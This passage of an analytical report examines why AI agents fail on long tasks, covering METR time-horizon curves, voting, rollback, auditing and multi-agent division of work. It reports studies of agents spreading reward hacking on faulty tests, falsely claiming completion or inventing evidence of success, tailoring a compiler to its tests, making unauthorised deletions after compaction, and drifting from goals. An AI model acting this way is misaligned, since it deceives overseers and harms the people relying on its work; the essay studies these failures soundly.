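This is Ord's formula when κ is 1. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task proceeds, and if κ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Hamilton estimated κ at below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. A κ of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is much closer to METR's figures than the 93 minutes given by Ord's formula.

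In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate as a starting assumption because of this analysis. He noted that a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, but he found it telling that κ was clearly below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout the task but much the same κ. Ord had expected an unusually low κ for Opus 4.5, given its good 50% horizon and mediocre 80% horizon, but the estimate was ordinary. He tentatively attributed this to noise.

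People's success rates fall even more slowly as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed only 0.4% of the time at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Hamilton's κ for people is 0.37, which gives 22%. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

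Hamilton favours the natural explanation, that people are better at noticing and fixing their own errors. That would mean agents lack something that a lower error rate alone won't supply. But the human curve combines results from many people. If each person had a constant failure rate and the rates differed, those with higher rates would tend to fail early and the combined curve would flatten, as Ord noted in the Forethought paper. METR also says its human testers often failed for irrelevant reasons. I would be slow to infer a basic difference between human and machine work from this comparison.

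Zhao shows that the same doubt applies to the agents. Any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5's ratio is 0.09, well within that range. The right mix of easy and hard tasks could produce its curve even if the failure rate rose during every task. So Hamilton's κ describes the pooled results correctly, but it can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works. Ord's retraction therefore went further than the evidence required.

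### What repeated runs and controlled tests add

Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish some of these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed on all four runs of a one-hour task as on one run of an equally hard four-hour task. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. This holds even when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. On that evidence, success on tasks of a given difficulty falls faster with length than a constant failure rate allows, which is the opposite of what the pooled curve suggests.

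Zhao's own reanalysis mostly supports this. In its main version, nine of the ten leading models in METR's January 2026 data show this faster fall, with 95% intervals that exclude a constant rate. But none does when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. The result therefore depends on experts' estimates of how long tasks take people, and it assumes that repeated runs are independent.

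Even a solid result would leave open whether failures build up during a long task or long tasks are harder from the start. METR's data can't settle this, because no task in the suite has both a short and a long version.

Zhao tested models on chains of small sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The 24-step task is identical to the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B got these 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 (72%) when they opened the longer one. If every step had the same chance of success, the short-task result would predict a 76% success rate over all 48 steps (p^n), but the model had already fallen below that by the halfway point. The drop was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to 96.

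For these models, then, p depends on n, and accuracy measured on short tasks overstates the chance of success on long ones. This is the strongest support for the objection in the 2026 tests. But both models are small and did sums without tools, so the size of the effect may not be the same for a leading agent working on a company's accounts.

### How much is noise

Some of the gap between 93 and 27 minutes may come from measurement error. METR's original 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, notes that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in the range that mattered most for models of that period, so one or two extra successes could change the estimate a lot.

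Both horizons come from a single curve, so better results on hard tasks can also flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges. An agent that improves at long tasks can therefore appear to get worse at short ones.

Failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve. In a METR research note, Barry (2026) reanalysed the results for Claude Opus 4.6, counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, because a few odd failures had been making the curve shallower. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours from a 50% horizon of nine hours, so most of the mismatch disappears.

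METR's 80% horizons have been consistently below the half-life prediction, whereas random noise would put some models above it and others below. The problems in Barry's note, by contrast, shift every model in the same direction. Errors in the human times probably lower the 80% horizons by about a fifth, and using other reasonable curves raises them by up to 100% for recent models. These biases could explain a large part of the gap, but not why repeated runs so often give the same result, so differences between tasks remain the best-supported explanation of the flat curve.

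For work that needs very high reliability, the choice of curve matters more than any of these corrections. The half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives seven seconds. That difference is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Ord reports that a Weibull curve can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve predicts. He slightly prefers the Weibull, but considers horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

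## How checking, retrying and dividing the work offset errors

The formula p^n assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and a check repairs a share d of the errors before they affect anything else. The effective error rate is then e(1 − d), and the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e(1 − d))^n.

In the 200-step monthly close, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 13% chance of producing correct accounts without checks. If checks catch and repair half the errors, the chance rises to 37%. If they catch and repair 90%, it rises to about 82%, the same as for an unchecked agent with a tenth of the error rate. For a 99% chance of correct accounts, checks would have to catch and repair 99.5% of errors.

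Such checks work only if something notices the error, the error can be reversed, and the checker doesn't make the same mistake. Comparing the schedule of prepayments with last year's would reveal the misposted insurance premium, but adding up debits and credits wouldn't. The agent can move $5,500 to the balance sheet while the month is still open, but it can't recall a report that a bank has already used to decide on a loan. A second copy of the model may also treat the whole premium as a cost of the current month and approve the entry. If the checker shares a fifth of the agent's errors, d can't rise above 80% and the chance of correct accounts can't rise above 67%, however often the checker looks.

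Checks can introduce errors too. A reviewer that catches 90% of mistakes but spoils one correct step in a thousand lowers the 82% to 67%.

### Voting on a million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took error correction to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution in 2025 usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, then failed completely as the number rose.

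MAKER uses fresh agents for every move. Each agent receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. Several agents answer the same question independently, and the system accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are very long or badly formatted, because a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to produce both.

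Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps when p is 99%, and about once in a billion when p is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Without voting, it would have made about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle, but MAKER made none with a lead of three.

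Longer tasks need only slightly more voting, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the same formula, requiring a two-vote lead would raise the chance of a correct monthly close from 13% to 98%, at about twice the cost of a single attempt.

That figure assumes that errors are independent and that the model is right more often than wrong at every step. If p is 40%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. So if a model usually records a year's insurance as a cost of one month, voting will make that mistake more likely. Even in the puzzle, errors weren't fully independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors.

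The puzzle was also a very favourable case. The prompt gave every agent a working procedure, so none had to devise a plan. A short description of the disks contained everything else an agent needed to know, and the strategy allowed only one correct move at each step, so a program could count matching votes. In accounting, two good explanations of a jump in costs will be worded differently, and the fact that shows an explanation is wrong may be in another ledger. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and their main experiment tested only the first.

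The steps also have to be tiny. If each agent makes many moves before the vote, exact agreement becomes rare and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains theoretically why splitting a task and checking each part can bring errors close to zero. It assumes that checks never approve a wrong result, so it doesn't cover debate between agents, in which an agent can argue persuasively for a false answer.

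### Saving, rolling back and auditing

Most work doesn't come in steps small enough to vote on. Several systems from 2026 let an agent work for longer stretches and then help it recover from mistakes.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and context from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

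One test of AgentRewind shows why going back to an earlier point can work better than pressing on or starting again. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones untouched. It repaired the library, but then ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. An agent that pressed on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started afresh after each failure recovered the originals but lost its repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

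Across 82 engineering assignments, AgentRewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62% to 88%. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one both with AgentRewind, which rescued 30%, and without it, which rescued 8%. The gain depended on restoring the files, restoring the context and including a note. Success fell to 66% when the harness restored the files but not the context, to 51% when it left out the note, and to 44% when it restored the context but not the files. The last two figures are below the 62% for an agent with no rollback.

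The tests made it easy for the agent to notice errors, though, because after every submission a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. The harness also restores only files in the agent's workspace, so an accounting agent could restore a spoiled spreadsheet but not reverse a payment to the wrong supplier.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting errors. A manager sets one subtask at a time, an executor with a fresh context carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager counts a subtask as complete only if the auditor has found evidence of it, whatever the executor reports. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the success rate on 114 computer tasks rose from 52% to 81%. On a set of harder desktop tasks, which typically take people about 1.6 hours, it rose only from 3% to 8%.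 With Claude Opus 4.7, the number of successes on 34 of the harder tasks rose from seven to 12.

Auditing accounted for up to 38% of the text the system generated and processed, but it didn't always increase the total amount of text. The total more than doubled on the 114 computer tasks and fell by 24% on a set of command-line tasks, where success still rose from 70% to 77%.

These gains are far larger than the 1.2 percentage points that a more realistic harness added in the accounting test by Benchek and colleagues. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. An auditor can easily spot a missing file or a program that doesn't run. Most of the accounting failures, however, were reasoning errors, and an auditor running on the same model may well reason the same way. Ma and colleagues found small gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks. They write that an audit can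 detect a wrong result but can't give the model an ability it lacks.

### Dividing a project of any size

Cotra applied a similar idea to whole projects in March 2026, arguing that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. The parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another. Whoever writes the rules of the game, for example, soon needs to know how the graphics work. A month-long project benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and projects that take years of work nearly always have milestones and teams.

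If this pattern held without limit, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the project and others would do the pieces, using written records so that no single agent had to understand the whole.

Cotra still has doubts, and guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months, which is too long for an agent limited to 80 hours. But agents are cheap and patient enough to plan and document far more thoroughly than human teams do, and Cotra thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

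The longest horizon, about a work week in November 2026, is for a 50% chance of success, not for consistent success. Suppose a project has 50 pieces and an agent completes each piece half the time. The chance that it completes all of them at the first attempt is less than one in a quadrillion. If a reliable test identifies the failures and the agent can try each piece up to ten times, the chance of completing them all is 95%.

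The 95% figure again assumes independent attempts, but a model's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. Retrying therefore helps when an attempt fails by chance, but not when a piece is too hard for the agent. A single such piece can stop the project unless someone finds another way to divide the work. Even if every piece passes its test, the pieces may not fit together.

### A compiler and a Millennium Prize problem

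The best evidence for Cotra's argument comes from very large projects whose results a computer can check. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A commenter on LessWrong replied that AI does well on the longest of these tasks mainly because they are easy to divide and delegate. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to hand to a huge team with little context.

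*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes such a project. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. Carlini left the agents to write the code unsupervised and worked mostly on tests and feedback for them. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

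Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Running 16 agents was no better than running one. Carlini solved this by having the test program compile most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with the new compiler. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. The method relied on a finished product of the same kind, which few projects have.

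The agents never fixed some of the compiler's weaknesses. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and late in the project new features and repairs often broke things that had worked. Lattner, who built Clang, another well-known compiler, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and considered it real progress, comparable to early work by a strong team of undergraduates. But Lattner also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and doubted that the compiler would do well beyond them. In the formula, d was high for errors that the tests covered and low for the rest.

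OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort, on a problem that seems harder to divide. Cotra's example of a task that really takes one person a year was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even when the motion starts smoothly. It had been open for about 90 years. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

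Quanta Magazine described the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, and the direction was substantial. OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and gave opposite versions of the question to separate groups of agents. When the agents solved a related, easier problem, the researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used another agent to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

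So thousands of agents can make progress together even on a problem with no obvious parts. But failed attempts do unusually little harm in a mathematical search. A wrong proof wastes only computing time, and thousands of attempts can fail as long as one succeeds and someone can recognise it. By contrast, a firm that closes the books for a thousand clients has to get all thousand sets of accounts right.

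### Teams that check less and copy mistakes

Dividing work among agents can also cause failures that a single agent would avoid. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One assignment was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs down, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.

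Members of the team mostly kept to their own parts. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. But the size of the gap varied a lot. It was only one and five points for older models on the same task, and three points for Mythos Preview on a news recommender, where the explanation also fitted less well.

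Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. An accounting team might need something similar, because the agents handling bills, payroll and reconciliations could each do their part properly while nobody checked whether the month's profit made sense.

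In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, but all the agents shared one computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for one agent serving everyone. Adding a leader instructed to put the most valuable jobs first let teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. These agents had competing goals, so the results apply better to dealings between departments or firms than to a team with one employer.

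Copies of a model can fail together even when each reasons sensibly. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical information chose between two services. One could handle only six requests, yet sometimes all nine agents chose it and left the other idle. They would have completed more requests by choosing at random with suitable odds.

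Mistakes can also spread after a check has caught them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents running on an OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents who saw it there then cheated. So e rose among agents who read the record, even though the reviewer's d was over 99%.

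Simple measures can reduce cheating among agents. In one experiment, a single cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second warning. Clearing the history also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

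## Why AI agents lose track during long tasks

METR's data show that agents fail more often on longer software tasks, but they don't show why. The causes matter because the objection's fifth premise is that the gaps will last, and a weakness that newer models no longer have is poor evidence for that.

### Carrying out a plan that is already made

An agent may fail because it doesn't know what to do, or because it slips while doing it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which only slips were possible. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the task supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only had to carry out the steps.

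Sinha and colleagues first tested models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The models had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula p^n, its average step accuracy was below 95.5%, so it must have got worse after the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

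To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models did worse than on turn one, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. They did worse still as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models first learn to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

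Increasing model size fixed only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they were still less accurate when it contained wrong answers.

Reasoning before each answer made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models that did this were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in their history was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well, may also have trained them to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the text.

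Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their totals used up the context window sooner, and some models made new mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote helped only slightly. Hiding all but the latest turns helped, but only because the running total already contained everything the models needed from the earlier turns. MAKER's agents had the same advantage in the million-move puzzle.

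The researchers also gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. A 200-step monthly close would need roughly half that error rate to have a 99% chance of being correct. Bookkeeping steps are harder than small sums, but by 2025 the best models could follow a simple procedure for a very long time.

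### Whether an agent should see its own mistakes

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work because it is often unclear which steps were wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Past errors don't always do harm, though. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% of those of the same type.

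Even if seeing errors causes more errors, hiding them from an agent can make its later work worse. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this at 319 points where an agent had just stored a wrong value. They restored the exact situation and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few values ended up right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Editing the record to show that the agent had stored the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still stored.

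In the monthly close, deleting the misposted insurance bill from the agent's transcript would leave the $5,500 in the wrong account and remove the evidence the agent needs to correct the mistake.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rarely rejected a wrong claim in their own reasoning, but often rejected the same words when they seemed to come from a user or a tool. This supports using a separate auditor, but only modestly, because the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

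### Losing the state of the task

An agent's context holds its observations, constraints, progress and remaining steps, but the agent can lose track of these even when all the information is still there. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the context grew, which researchers call context rot. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated themselves.

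Harnesses therefore often replace the context with a summary, a step called compaction, well before the window is full. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), waiting until the window is nearly full leaves old errors in the context for many steps, while summarising at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and remove information it still needs.

A summary can also leave out a rule. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to tidy an email inbox without deleting anything the user hadn't approved. Before compaction, it made no unauthorised deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction, it made them in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the rule was not the whole problem.

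*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can usually reread a specification from a file, but a rule the user typed in passing may exist only in the conversation. A bookkeeping agent would still have the invoices after compaction, but it might lose the owner's remark that one customer has until March to pay. Tests that keep all their requirements in files will miss this problem.

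The share of failures caused by running out of memory varies a lot between models. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a set of gradually lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and robot arms. An AI model then sorted the 1,995 failures among 3,132 runs into seven kinds. Running out of memory accounted for 18% of failures by GPT-5-mini but only 2% of those by Claude Sonnet 4. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step or doing steps in the wrong order, were the largest group for both, at 65% and 47% respectively.

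Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors, memory failures and forgotten instructions come to dominate as tasks get longer. Their detailed counts give little support to the claim about memory. A summary chart attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions combined, but the detailed figures are 21% for one model and 7% for the other, which can't average 27.5%. An AI labelled the failures, and people checked its labels on only 40 runs. Planning errors do seem to be a prominent cause of failure, but the exact percentages seem unreliable.

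### Early assumptions that nobody revisits

Many failures begin with a wrong belief that the agent never checks. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 runs in which seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, failed command-line tasks. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run. The runs typically lasted 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

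In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so it assumed the command had worked. It built the entire site in the wrong folder and didn't find out until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. The misposted insurance premium is a similar case.

Unverified assumptions like this caused 31% of the failures, more than any other error. In another 15% the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement, and in 24% it lacked necessary knowledge. Agents also made errors in successful runs, and recovered from at least one in 71% of them. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successes and failures, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successes and did so in time in only 37% of the failures.

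A November 2026 study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* by Wang, Wen and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the runs where the researchers could measure when the error occurred, it typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. When agents changed their plans, they usually chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

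Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that rollback, which restores an agent's earlier state, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have repeated it.

The study has serious weaknesses. An AI model did all the labelling, the runs came from older systems, and some failures weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the source collection, a content filter had crashed the agent in charge. Both this study and the human-reviewed one looked for causes in hindsight, which favours early causes because almost any late mistake has something questionable before it. Still, both found that faults start early and that agents often ignore evidence of them.

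### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also gradually stop following instructions it still remembers. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested this over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. Every agent drifted from its goal to some degree, particularly when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course.

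Newer models drift much less under such pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximise profit at a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to that goal. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. If a firm uses a cheap model for routine work and a better one for the difficult parts, the better model could therefore inherit the cheap one's drift.

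Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded drift in 36 of their 95 failed runs. They also describe a separate run in which an agent ended up pursuing only one subtask. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

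### Stopping before the work is done

Agents also fail at long tasks by treating them as finished too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3.7-Max was given a research task with several stages. After about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to test it. It then said it was ready for its next instruction and stopped without running any experiments.

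*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) measured early stopping on two sets of tasks in which agents could keep improving their work. On the first set, agents chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after using 32% of the available budget. On the second, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, typically about halfway through. Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it was an improvement. On the first set, 87% of the agents that stopped early claimed the work was complete, and agents checked the time in only one run in ten.

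Agents often claim to have finished a task when they haven't. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs in which the agent hadn't done everything required. Claude Opus 5 was the most trustworthy, but 12% of its claims were false. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their test cases, the agent declared itself done 1,074 times. In 393 of those instances, it had left a wrong value in place after receiving confirmation that the value was stored.

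When an agent can't complete a task, it sometimes claims success anyway. Zhao, Li and colleagues found invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover. This is worse for an employer than an agent openly giving up, because someone has to check all the work to find the false reports.

On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), however, agents failed mainly because they ran out of time. Only 14 runs stopped early with at least three quarters of the available credit. An agent that judged time well would avoid both mistakes by working faster on some tasks and continuing for longer on others.

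### What training does and doesn't teach

Lawrence Chan, who has worked at METR, thinks models are worse at long tasks because they probably trained on fewer of them. Short tasks are easier to create, and the same amount of computing covers more of them. A long task needs a realistic setting, confirmation that it can be solved and a reliable way to grade the result. METR has had trouble finding people to complete its longest tasks, which gives an idea of how hard such tasks are to create.

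Long tasks also provide less feedback during training. Suppose an agent's computing use is proportional to the time a person would need, so that one eight-hour task uses as much computing as 48 ten-minute tasks. If reinforcement learning gives a single pass or fail at the end of each task, the short tasks produce 48 results and the long one produces one. At 50 actions per ten minutes, that one result covers 2,400 actions. If a monthly close failed because of a problem that began with an insurance bill at step 12, the result wouldn't identify that step.

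The gap is wider when the agent nearly always fails. The average information in a pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the chance of passing. A result is worth one bit when q is 50%, but only 0.29 bits when q is 5%. An agent that passes half its ten-minute tasks and 5% of its day-long ones therefore gets about 170 times as much information from the short tasks for the same computing.

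This disadvantage shrinks as agents improve. Once an agent passes half its day-long tasks, the ratio falls from 170 to 48. Rewards during a task also help. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) grades parts of a task separately, and cites research in which predicting the final reward early improved the training of coding agents and reduced its cost. A reliable grade every hour would give the day-long task eight results and cut the ratio from 48 to six. But someone has to decide what to grade, and an agent may learn to get good grades without doing the work.

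Scarce feedback has not stopped time horizons from growing, so skills learned on short tasks must carry over to long ones to some extent. They may carry over less well to decisions that rarely come up in short tasks, such as what to record for later, when to question the plan and whether to use the remaining time.

### Five explanations and how they hold up

Chan also offers five hypotheses about what makes long tasks hard for current models, whatever their training.

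**Long tasks need more judgement.** A month-long project involves taste and other people's wishes, so it is harder to specify and test than a ten-line function. The failure studies provide little evidence on this, because nearly all their tasks have definite answers. The best evidence is that models did much worse on the tasks in METR's November suite that call for judgement.

**Long tasks need more specialised knowledge.** Chan doubts that this explains METR's results, since models have good knowledge of the relevant fields. Missing knowledge did cause 24% of the failures in the study by Zhao, Li and colleagues, but they didn't show that it matters more as tasks get longer.

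**More steps give more chances of a random slip.** This must be part of the explanation, but if it were all of it, fatal errors would be spread fairly evenly over a run, and the two hindsight studies found most of them near the beginning. A model's repeated attempts at the same task are also more consistent than we would expect from random slips alone.

**Long runs put models in unfamiliar situations, where they may also imitate their own errors.** Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this imitation directly, but found that it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned first. Agents still imitated other agents in the experiments on inherited drift and the spread of cheating. In the HORIZON study, an AI judge attributed only about 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks, and none elsewhere, to accumulated past errors. That probably understates the problem, because the judge gave each failure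 one main cause.

**Long tasks require managing time and effort.** Chan thinks people neglect this explanation, and the 2026 evidence supports it well. Agents stop with most of their budget unused, rarely check the time and keep repairing the wrong thing. In the study by Zhao, Li and colleagues, misdirected repairs made up 39% of the steps agents wasted after a run could no longer succeed.

Better reasoning or larger models directly address the causes that have shrunk most, which are slips in following a known procedure, the harm from long contexts in simple tasks, and drift under pressure. Rules lost in summaries, false claims of completion and early stopping still appear in tests from the second half of 2026. It is harder to tell whether agents now make fewer unchecked assumptions, because the two most detailed studies of this problem used older models.

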